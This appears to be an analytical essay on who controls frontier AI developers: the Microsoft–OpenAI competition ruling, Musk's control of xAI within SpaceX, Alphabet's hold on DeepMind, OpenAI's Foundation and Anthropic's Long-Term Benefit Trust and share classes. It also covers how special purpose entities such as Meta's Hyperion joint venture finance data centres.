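The conclusion is defensible, since a company that can regularly act against an investor's wishes is not under that investor's control. But outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, and later made a submission about Microsoft's position in five critical inputs to its business. The published decision omits the names of those inputs and most examples of how Microsoft used its leverage, because the companies requested commercial confidentiality.

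The authority had little trouble with the legal layers, tracing OpenAI's operating company up to the nonprofit in a few lines. It had more difficulty with contracts that kept changing and with how Microsoft and OpenAI behaved in practice. Because the authority was investigating competition, its finding concerns commercial policy. However, the decision also records that OpenAI chooses which models to develop and what research to pursue, which suggests that Microsoft was not making the main safety decisions either.

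Other authorities mostly reached similar conclusions, according to Vaithyanathan. Germany's competition agency decided that Microsoft's cooperation with OpenAI was not subject to merger control. In Britain, Microsoft's deal with Mistral and Amazon's with Anthropic also fell outside merger control. Brazil's authority cleared three deals in 2026, including one between Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company.

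Microsoft hired some of the staff of Inflection, another AI developer, and acquired certain assets without buying the company. Britain treated this as a merger and cleared it on its merits. Brazil considered it an ordinary acquisition in substance and ordered a review under a rule that covers deals below the usual revenue thresholds. Authorities can therefore look past a deal's legal form, at least when most of a business has in effect moved from one company to another.

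Vaithyanathan argues that these tests miss power that builds up through partial stakes and supply contracts. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, for example, Microsoft held about 27% of the company but gave up its right of first refusal on computing power. Neither the old nor the new arrangement amounted to control. A broader test could catch such arrangements earlier, but Vaithyanathan concedes that it could also catch ordinary investments. AI safety is a further reason for caution, because a very loose definition would spread control among so many investors and suppliers that none of them would clearly be answerable. A finding that Microsoft lacks control at least leaves responsibility with OpenAI's own board, where an overseer can find it.

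### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI has gone through more corporate layers in two years than most developers, yet there has never been much doubt about who controls it. In March 2025 Elon Musk's xAI bought X, which Musk also controlled. The deal probably created a holding company with two subsidiaries, one for AI and one for the social network, according to TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026), which pieced the structure together from Nevada state filings and press reports. SpaceX and Tesla, the electric car maker that Musk runs, each agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI. In February 2026 SpaceX bought the rest of xAI, apparently by way of new companies set up in Nevada for the purpose.

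Because the companies were private, outsiders could only guess at the details. The blog sets out three possible legal forms for the acquisition and considers one unlikely. The deal was probably meant to fund xAI, which reportedly needed as much as $1 billion a month, while SpaceX had cash to spare. This resembles Almeida and Wolfenzon's account, in which a controller uses the profits of an established business to fund a new one, although SpaceX ended up owning all of xAI rather than just a controlling stake.

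Private ownership also removed several checks. If two listed companies under Musk's control had merged, independent directors would ordinarily have negotiated the terms, banks would have given opinions on the price, shareholders would have voted, and someone would probably have sued. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' liability, observes that Musk could instead set the relative values of the two companies, close the deal and tell investors afterwards. It adds that this may only postpone scrutiny until the company sells shares to the public.

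Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes in SpaceX after its share sale, according to the company's prospectus. Class B shareholders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors. Because Musk holds most of the Class B shares and a majority of all votes, he can choose the whole board. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), pension funds objected that Musk could lose these positions only if he voted for his own removal.

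The other shareholders have few ways to object:

- To sue the directors on the company's behalf, shareholders need 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the expected offering price.
- To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, shareholders need 3% of the voting shares and must canvass the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone other than Musk has less than 18% between them, so they would have to canvass Musk.
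- Disputes go to a Texas business court without a jury, and shareholders can't combine their claims in a class action.

The gap between votes and profits is a small part of this problem. The pension funds put Musk's stake at 42% of the equity. In Bebchuk and colleagues' model, if the worse of two projects gave a controller with that stake an extra private benefit worth 3% of the project's value, the controller would choose it only if the better project were worth less than about 4% more. Musk has far more to lose from a bad decision at SpaceX than the investor at the top of the 51% pyramid has at company C. But the charter lets Musk own businesses that compete with SpaceX, which could increase his private benefits.

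No one can overrule Musk. If SpaceX's safety staff wanted to delay a model that Musk wanted to release, they could appeal only to directors he had chosen. Outsiders can learn this from the first page of the prospectus, without untangling the group's structure.

Removing a layer doesn't help either. In May 2026 Musk said that xAI would dissolve as a separate company and become "SpaceXAI, the AI products from SpaceX" (Xinhua, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). The structure became simpler, but the same person remained in charge. Outsiders may even be worse off, since a separate company at least has its own directors and records.

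### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind belongs to Google, and Alphabet owns Google outright. In the pyramid formula, each wholly owned company multiplies the controller's share of profits by one. Alphabet could therefore put ten more wholly owned holding companies above its AI laboratory without creating a gap between control and profits. The existing gap comes from the founders' shares in Alphabet, which carry extra votes.

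There is a reasonable case for supervoting shares. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, notes that Alphabet's founders used the control such shares gave them to fund risky projects that took a decade to succeed, though at many other companies this control has kept failing leaders in place. It could help or harm safety, because founders could hold back a profitable model despite impatient shareholders or release a dangerous one over their objections.

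Google DeepMind's commitments depend on the support of its parent, Alphabet. Suppose the laboratory promises not to release a model until it has finished certain tests, and Alphabet's leaders decide that a competitor is getting too far ahead to wait. The laboratory's managers can argue, but Alphabet's board has the final say. Giving the laboratory its own board would make little difference, since Alphabet could replace the directors.

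The promise would be firmer if someone outside Alphabet could enforce it. A contract could let an independent body veto releases, or a charter could reserve board seats for people Alphabet doesn't choose. A statute such as California's SB 53 can partly do this by making developers follow their safety frameworks. But developers can usually revise those frameworks, and the parent of a wholly owned unit can insist on a revision.

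Hidden control and unchecked control call for different remedies. Full disclosure of shareholdings would have exposed the Charoen Pokphand group's control of CP Northeastern. Disclosure would help much less at Alphabet or SpaceX, where the public already knows who holds the votes. A regulator who wants a lasting safety commitment from Google DeepMind would do better to obtain it from Alphabet, along with a right to enforce it.

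## Nonprofit parents and trusts as a check on the company

OpenAI has a nonprofit parent that appoints the company's directors, and Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its board. Both exist so that someone other than investors can restrain the company, which makes them the best counterexample to the idea that layers of corporate structure hinder oversight. How much they help depends on who could stop the release of a dangerous model, who could remove that person, and how an outsider would find out.

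### How OpenAI's nonprofit stayed in control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit business to raise money and capped what investors could earn from it. The nonprofit controlled this business through OpenAI GP LLC, which it wholly owned, so the extra company made the chain of control longer but no weaker. Investors put their money in further down the chain and got a claim on profits but no vote on the nonprofit's board.

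The nonprofit's directors used their power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but had to take him back when the staff threatened to leave. The directors most concerned about safety then lost their seats, and several prominent safety researchers eventually left to start competing companies, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*.

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024. Jennings had the authority to do so because Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit under state law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings's office hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, and worked with California's attorney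 general. Under pressure from both states, OpenAI dropped the plan in 2025 and agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge.

OpenAI's new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit above it took the name OpenAI Foundation.

This episode is the best evidence that an extra layer of corporate structure can help outsiders oversee a company. Because OpenAI had a nonprofit parent, the two attorneys general examined its restructuring plan for a year and had enough leverage to change it. If it had been an ordinary corporation, its board and stockholders could have restructured it without asking either of them.

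### What the attorneys general obtained

*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), written by the chair of OpenAI's board, reports that the Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion when the deal closed. The Foundation held about 26% of the company, which implies a total value of about $500 billion. It will receive more shares if the company's value reaches a set milestone. The Foundation controls the company through a separate right to choose its directors.

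Delaware agreed not to object to the deal in return for several commitments:

- Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
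- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board and committee meetings. The chair also receives the information that the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about safety.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes in its governance.

The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than the balancing of interests that ordinary public benefit corporation law requires. An OpenAI director who approved a risky release because a delay would hurt the share price would be breaking a commitment to the state. California obtained more general commitments.

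On paper, the Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the chief executive and every investor object. The committee answers to the Foundation's board, and the Foundation has no stockholders who could vote that board out.

One argument that this control is illusory is that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors is mostly its own directors' power to remove themselves. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that the directors were no more constrained than their predecessors had been in 2023. The condition that OpenAI met in September 2026 requires at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to have no seat on the company's board, but while two directors can raise concerns, they can't outvote the rest.

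The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake. Taylor presents this as an advantage, because the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation can give away. The Foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to health research and to defences against the risks of AI. But if halting a release cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion at the October 2025 valuation, more than half of that commitment. Under Delaware's rule, the company's directors must ignore such losses when safety is at issue, but anyone else would find it very hard to show that the directors had considered them.

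An outsider might never hear about a dispute over a release. None of the commitments in Delaware's announcement requires the committee to publish its decisions. If the committee never halts a model, the public can't tell whether it saw no reason to or was unwilling to. The attorney general gets advance notice of changes in governance, which is useful but doesn't cover particular models. To learn more, Delaware had to subpoena OpenAI, which it did after the Hugging Face break-in.

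### Who can enforce OpenAI's mission

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now competes with it, sued to enforce its nonprofit mission, which he accused the company of abandoning. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. Gioino also notes that former directors testified that Altman had misled them. Litigation can bring out facts about a board that no governance document requires anyone to disclose, even when the plaintiff loses.

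After Musk's defeat, the state attorneys general are the outsiders with the clearest right to hold OpenAI to its mission. A member of the public who thinks the Foundation is neglecting safety can complain to them, but the attorneys general decide whether to act, and Frazier doubts they have the resources or the will.

The commitments may also change. Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the October 2025 agreement should its structure make a share sale difficult. That is speculation, but negotiated commitments are weaker because the same parties can renegotiate them. OpenAI would still have to ask the attorneys general, since it could not remove the Foundation's powers by a vote of its investors.

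Critics have also pointed out that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried thinks this matters little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. That seems right, since a specific power to halt a release matters more than a word in a mission statement, provided that somebody is willing to use it.

### Anthropic's trust

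Anthropic never had a nonprofit parent. It is a public benefit corporation, but it considered that form too weak by itself because the directors still answer only to stockholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this weakness matters most when a business imposes large costs on people who have no contract with it. Customers who dislike a product can demand a lower price or go elsewhere, but someone harmed by a criminal who used an AI model had no chance to bargain with the company.

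Anthropic's remedy was to create a stockholder with no money at stake. When it closed its third major funding round in 2023, it issued special stock, called Class T, to a trust with five trustees. The stock carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors, a number that was to rise to a majority within four years. Anthropic expected the trustees to get involved in extreme cases, not ordinary commercial decisions. For example, they were to make sure that leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else.

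Anthropic's board chose the original trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so in principle neither investors nor executives can fill the trust with allies.

Lawyers call this arrangement a purpose trust because it serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries. Someone else must therefore be able to complain if the trustees neglect that aim. Under terms known before the share filing, Anthropic itself can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trust thus depends on enforcement by the people it is supposed to restrain, whereas a public official can enforce OpenAI's mission.

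*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, presents the trust as an attempt to use corporate governance to make AI development safer. The three served as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they are well placed to explain the design but hardly neutral. Anthropic itself has described the trust as an experiment that it was not ready to recommend to others.

Anthropic left a way to undo the trust because it was an experiment. Most changes to the trust need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, on the theory that there will be less need to experiment and more at stake.

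For years outsiders could not judge how strong this protection was, because Anthropic kept the trust agreement secret. A discussion under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* distinguishes governance that is "ineffective by design" from governance that looks sound but fails in practice. OpenAI's board failed in practice in 2023, whereas Anthropic's critics suspected a flaw in the trust's design. Nobody outside the company could show that these critics were wrong while the supermajority remained secret.

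The trust has also gone without the board majority it was entitled to. In early October 2026 it had the right to fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, but one of the four had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Under the company's charter, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have decided an evenly split vote on a release. The trust could have prevented this at any time by filling the seat, so the structure was not at fault.

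### The founders' share

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its plan to sell shares to the public, and on 10 November it began presenting the offer to investors, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. The filing adds a second centre of power beside the trust. It divides the company's common stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but no more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
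| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

The general vote covers almost everything stockholders decide, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. But the percentages for Classes A and F do not apply to the trust's seats, so a majority of the founders can't simply vote out the directors the trust has elected. Together, the trust and the founders can choose the whole board, and public stockholders normally can't choose any directors.

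Any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority of them agrees, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). This gives the public a real say only when the founders are divided. Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' voting share. That share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

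The founders' share of the vote is much larger than their share of the profits, and the gap will grow. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of Anthropic, so together the founders own roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the general vote.

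In Bebchuk and colleagues' economic model, control with a small financial stake encourages wasteful decisions. Suppose the founders acted as one person with 2% of the profits, and the worse of two projects brought them an extra private benefit worth 3% of its value. They would choose it even if the other project were worth more than twice as much. But the founders would say that indifference to profit is the purpose of the arrangement. Someone with a small financial stake loses little money by delaying a lucrative AI model, and a strong personal preference for safety works like any other private benefit in the economic model. The structure gives the founders unusual freedom to sacrifice investors' money, but it doesn't determine whether they would do so for safety, for prestige or to stay ahead of OpenAI.

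### Who could stop a release at Anthropic

Reports differ on how much the trust can do directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a *Wall Street Journal* article that appeared a few days before the filing, says the trust can block important decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The charter that loops examined gave the trust a right to advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Notice gives the trustees time to act, but they would have to act through the directors.

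If the trustees believe that a model due for release next week is dangerous, they can tell the executives and press the four directors they elect. Those directors are a majority of a full board and could order a delay. If they refused, the trustees could replace them, though finding willing successors within a week would be difficult. OpenAI's committee has much more direct power because it can halt a release itself.

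Anthropic's trustees have less to lose by objecting than OpenAI's Foundation does, because they are meant to be financially disinterested, while the Foundation owns shares worth many billions of dollars. But a trustee can still hope for a job at Anthropic. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become the company's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). His move does not show that he or any other trustee was lenient with the company, but a rule against owning shares does little to address the incentive of a future job. A waiting period before trustees could take jobs at Anthropic would be a simple remedy.

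The trust has also left some seats empty for months. Two of its five seats were vacant until it appointed Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, in October, and one was still vacant at the time of the filing. The other trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. They are accomplished, but none is an AI safety researcher. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If so, the trustees will depend heavily on other people to tell them when a model is dangerous.

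The two members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. According to the same report, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, the stock exchange where it plans to list, because the trust controls most board seats. Nasdaq normally requires an independent committee for nominating directors but exempts controlled companies, and Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on that committee. The trust is supposed to make the board more independent, but its control of board seats is what makes this exemption available.

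### What outsiders can now read

The share filing made Anthropic much easier to study. Its 33 exhibits, described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), include the charter, the bylaws, the trust agreement and the founders' agreement. They also include two agreements under which Dario Amodei votes shares that belong to two charities, a form of influence that a list of stockholders would not show. As late as 7 October, loops were trying to infer the trust's terms from stray references in the charter.

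Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets behind some of Google's funding. Securities rules allow a company to withhold information that is both confidential and not important to investors. An overseer might still want to see the targets, because a developer that needs to hit a revenue target to receive billions of dollars has a strong reason not to delay a product.

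Anthropic's trust began to elect directors long before the public could read its terms, which came out only when the company wanted to sell shares. A developer that stays private can keep such an agreement to itself for as long as it likes. Publishing a trust agreement takes almost no money or effort, and it is hard to think of a good safety reason for keeping it secret.

Outsiders can learn from documents who has the power to act, but not whether anyone has used it. A listed American company must report a director's departure within days, so outsiders would notice if the trust replaced a director. They might not learn about a warning that persuaded the board to delay a model, or one that the board ignored. Anthropic (2026) has published a Public Benefit Report that ends with a commentary from the trust, and plans to publish one every year. That goes beyond what Delaware requires. But a trustee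 is unlikely to announce a serious dispute in the company's report on its own progress.

### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, compare these designs with an older one. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that Ben & Jerry's would have independent directors who could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The directors chose their own successors, so Unilever could not easily remove them.

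The arrangement caused little public trouble for two decades. In 2021, the independent directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected. As Gioino recounts, several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, worth almost $1 billion in total. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, a loss of at least $20 billion. In 2022, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company the right to sell the ice cream there permanently. It later spun off its ice cream businesses.

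Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that people with the power to protect a mission may hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales, but their actions made those sales permanent. OpenAI's directors thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe company, but he remained there after they had left.

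The size of the damage to Unilever is uncertain. Many things move a large company's shares over six months, so the fall in the first week is better evidence than the $20 billion. The OpenAI example is also uncertain, because nobody knows what the company would have done if its directors had left Altman alone. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have tried such an arrangement, which is too few to establish a general rule. They note that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI to found their own AI companies, did not adopt one. The two founders may have doubted its value, or only expected investors to dislike it.

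Ben & Jerry's independent directors sat inside a subsidiary, so the parent company could override them or dispose of the whole business, whereas OpenAI's Foundation sits at the top and has no owner who can sell it. Its weakness in 2023 was that staff could leave. In both cases, the people with formal authority depended on others who could go elsewhere, and a better charter would not have changed that. A government order to halt a release would be harder to escape by leaving, since employees who moved to another developer in the same country would still be subject to the law.

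### The power to overrule the trust

Fried prefers Anthropic's design because a supermajority of stockholders can end the trustees' power. The trustees know this, so Fried expects them to back off if investors strongly oppose a plan. They can push the company in a certain direction but "can't go too far". This should prevent a disaster like the one at Ben & Jerry's.

For someone worried about safety, the same argument counts against the trust. Investors are likely to object most strongly to expensive delays, and delays are likely to be most expensive when the model is very capable. If trustees back off whenever investors care enough, they will be weakest in the extreme cases for which Anthropic created the trust. Fried mainly asks whether the arrangement can last without ruining the company. The argument is persuasive on that question, but it does not show that the trust could stop a dangerous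 release.

The share filing, which became public after Fried spoke in June 2026, also changes who could overrule the trustees. Class A stockholders can now have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so outside investors probably could not end the trust without the founders' help. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that.

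If that reading is correct, the trust is now better protected from investors but more exposed to Anthropic's management. That could be an improvement if the main danger is investors demanding a hasty release, but it is a serious weakness if the danger is that the founders misjudge a model, because the chief executive and the president are both among the seven founders. To act against the trust, those two would need the support of at least two other founders and of the employees. The employees might refuse, but in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

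## Special purpose entities and data-centre finance

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust sit above the company to influence its decisions. AI developers also set up entities alongside the company to own property and borrow money. A special purpose entity (SPE) is a separate legal entity that a company, called the sponsor, creates for one narrow task, such as owning a data centre and collecting the rent. SPEs have had a bad reputation since the Enron scandal, but they are common, and they now own data centres that cost more than $10 billion each.

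An ordinary subsidiary can start new businesses, and its parent can direct it more or less as it likes. An SPE's founding documents usually limit it to its task, and its sponsor is supposed to remain separate from it. According to *Special purpose entity*, an archived encyclopedia article, an entity too closely tied to its sponsor is only a subsidiary. A joint venture is a business that two or more companies own together, for any purpose. An SPE can also be a joint venture, as the training company fe.training's *Special Purpose Vehicle* explains, and the entity that owns Meta's Hyperion data centre is one example.

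### How a sponsor sets one up

Suppose Larkspur wants a second data centre, which will cost $10 billion, but doesn't want to borrow the money itself. Larkspur and an investment fund form a new company, Larkspur Campus.

1. Larkspur Holdings transfers the land and some half-finished buildings to Campus in return for shares. The fund puts in cash and takes most of the shares.
2. Campus's founding documents allow it only to own the site and rent it out. Because the site no longer belongs to Holdings, creditors of Holdings can't seize it if Holdings goes bankrupt. Lawyers call such an entity "bankruptcy-remote".
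3. Campus sells $8 billion of bonds to investors, who rely on the site and its rent for repayment.
4. Larkspur Research agrees to rent the data centre. To reassure the bondholders, Holdings also guarantees that the site will keep a minimum value.

The transfer moves the project's risk away from Larkspur, but the lease and the guarantee return some of it. If they cover most of the potential losses, Larkspur has in effect borrowed the $8 billion, even though Campus owes the debt.

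A sponsor may also rescue an SPE without having promised to. *Special Purpose Vehicles and Securitization* argues that companies that use SPEs repeatedly have a reason to bail them out, and that investors know this despite rules meant to keep sponsors and SPEs separate. The legal documents can therefore understate how much the sponsor stands to lose.

### When a sponsor must report the debt

Consolidation means reporting a parent and the entities it controls as if they were one company. If Holdings had to consolidate Campus, the $8 billion of bonds would appear on Holdings' balance sheet.

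Voting rights often don't show who controls an SPE, so American accounting rules have a separate test for variable interest entities (VIEs). A company must consolidate a VIE if it has both the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and a significant exposure to its losses or gains. The guarantee exposes Holdings to losses at Campus. Whether Holdings also has the power depends on which activities matter most. If the most important activities are building and running the site, Holdings must consolidate Campus, because Larkspur does both. If the most important activity is finding new tenants after Larkspur leaves, and the fund controls that, Holdings can leave the debt off its consolidated balance sheet.

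The test has no numerical threshold. The accounting firm EY calls it a "qualitative analysis" in a guide quoted in *Beyond the hype* (deepquarry and McKenna), a joint article by two accounting newsletters.

Before 2003, a sponsor generally had to consolidate an entity only if it held more than half of the voting shares. According to Demeré, Donohoe and Lisowsky, in *The economic effects of special purpose entities on corporate tax avoidance*, many sponsors stayed below that threshold and controlled the entity through leases and loan terms instead.

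Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, used SPEs to hide debt and to record income from deals with those same SPEs. Consolidating the SPEs into Enron's accounts would have cancelled out that income, because a company can't make a profit by trading with itself. Enron overstated its income by $591 million between 1997 and 2000, largely in this way. The Cato Institute argues that Enron's SPEs were so far from normal practice that they give a distorted view of SPEs in general, which companies have used to manage risk since the early 1970s.

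From 2003 to 2009, whether a sponsor had to consolidate an SPE in its accounts depended on who had most of the entity's risks or rewards. Under the current test, which replaced that one, a sponsor can't avoid consolidation just by holding 49% of the votes, but two competent accountants can now disagree about the same entity.

A fuller list of subsidiaries would not have exposed Enron's tax schemes, because the entities' names did not show what they were for. Demeré and colleagues searched the company's last Exhibit 21, the public list of subsidiaries, for the SPEs that a congressional report had linked to its aggressive tax avoidance. They found 17 of the 18 that could have been listed.

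### What studies of SPEs have found

Three studies, on reported profits, taxes and bank loans, identify SPEs using the method in *Special purpose vehicles* (Feng, Gramlich and Gupta, 2009). They count the subsidiaries listed in Exhibit 21 whose names show that they are partnerships, limited liability companies or trusts, the legal forms SPEs usually take.

Feng and colleagues tested whether companies use SPEs to manipulate their reported profits. Their data covered 6,473 companies between 1997 and 2004, with 22,604 yearly observations. For each company, they estimated how many SPEs it would have because of pressure on its financial reports, such as from heavy debt, and how many for economic or other reasons. They then looked for signs of manipulation, such as a tendency to report very small profits, since a company close to a loss can often find a way to avoid reporting one.

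For each additional SPE predicted from a company's reporting pressure, the probability that the company reported a small gain instead of a small loss rose by 18%. SPEs predicted from other motives showed no such pattern. Companies with more independent boards used fewer SPEs. The study's main weakness is that the researchers inferred motives from each company's circumstances and did not know why a company had created a particular entity.

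The tax study by Demeré and colleagues is larger, with 31,522 yearly observations of 4,732 American companies between 1997 and 2014. Companies with an average number of SPEs, about six, had a cash tax rate 3.3 percentage points lower than companies with none. The difference comes to about $22 million a year for each company that used SPEs and more than $330 billion in total, or roughly 6% of all federal corporate income tax collected in the period.

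An SPE reduces taxes indirectly. It can help a company do more of what the tax code already rewards, such as buying equipment or funding research, or move its patents somewhere with lower taxes. Demeré and colleagues conclude that the common forms of this tax avoidance seem to support lawmakers' aims, including research and investment. A large tax saving is therefore not proof of abuse.

Counting SPEs by name is crude. It would include a record label such as Roc Nation, if its parent listed it, just because it is a limited liability company. In one check, Demeré and colleagues found that the method picked up 38 of the 41 SPEs that a hotel company had listed separately. That suggests the method rarely misses an SPE, but it doesn't show how often the method counts entities that aren't SPEs. The proportion of companies in the sample with at least one SPE rose from 10.5% in 1997 to 66.8% in 2014,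 and some of that increase may only reflect the growing popularity of limited liability companies.

Kim, Song and Wang found that companies with special purpose entities (SPEs) tended to pay higher interest on bank loans and face stricter demands for collateral. Lenders may be charging for the uncertainty that SPEs create, or riskier companies may use more SPEs.

### Meta's Hyperion deal

In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital formed a joint venture to own Hyperion, a data centre campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds hold 80% and Meta holds 20% (Meta, 2025), and each side will pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs.

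Meta contributed to a venture with Blue Owl's funds land and unfinished buildings worth $4.3 billion after liabilities, according to passages from Meta's 2025 annual report in InvestSkill's *META 10-K Deep Dive*, an automated analysis. The funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta $2.55 billion. That left Meta with about $1.75 billion in the venture, a fifth of the total.

An SPE called Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of bonds to finance the project, according to the opinion column *Hyperion irony* (IFR, 2026). Press accounts are unclear about where Beignet sits in the structure. *Meta's $27 billion bet* (Goldman, 2025) describes it as the joint venture itself. But Meta's announcement describes the debt as funding for Blue Owl's contribution, which suggests that Beignet is a separate company through which Blue Owl's funds hold their 80%. Outsiders can't easily check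 this because the private bond sale did not require a public prospectus.

Meta will rent the whole campus, starting in 2029. Each lease runs for four years, with options to extend it to as many as 20, and the initial terms will cost about $12.3 billion in total. At that rate, repaying the bonds would take almost nine years of rent, even without interest. Bondholders therefore needed protection in case Meta left early.

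Meta provided a residual value guarantee that covers the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it, and certain other conditions apply, it must pay any shortfall between the property's value and a guaranteed amount. That amount is about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over time. If Meta left when the guaranteed amount was $20 billion and the campus was worth $12 billion, it would owe $8 billion. Demand for AI computing would probably be weak in that case, so Meta would have to pay when its AI business was already in trouble.

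In the 2025 annual report, Meta put its maximum possible loss from the venture at $45.95 billion:

| Part of the maximum loss | Approximate amount |
| --- | --- |
| Meta's existing stake | $1.8 billion |
| Initial lease payments | $12.3 billion |
| Money Meta still expects to put in | $3.8 billion |
| Guarantee | $28 billion |

This is a worst case. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it does not consider a payment probable.

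The rating agency S&P rated the bonds A+ because of Meta's backing, and the investment firm BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them. Yet they yielded 6.58% when issued, which Goldman describes as closer to the yield on junk bonds. IFR notes that Meta paid more than it would have on its ordinary debt. In return, Meta kept the borrowing off its balance sheet. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025) reports that Meta raised about $60 billion for data centres in October 2025 alone, and that half of that will not appear on its balance sheet as debt.

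### The argument over who controls Hyperion

Meta says in its annual report that it does not consolidate the venture because it lacks the "power to direct the activities that most significantly impact the Venture's economic performance". Meta could lose up to $45.95 billion, which is a significant exposure, so its case for not consolidating depends entirely on the claim that it lacks this power.

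In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Meta says the most important decisions concern "remarketing" the campus, which includes negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Meta concluded that it does not have the power to direct these decisions, although it manages construction and looks after the property for the venture.

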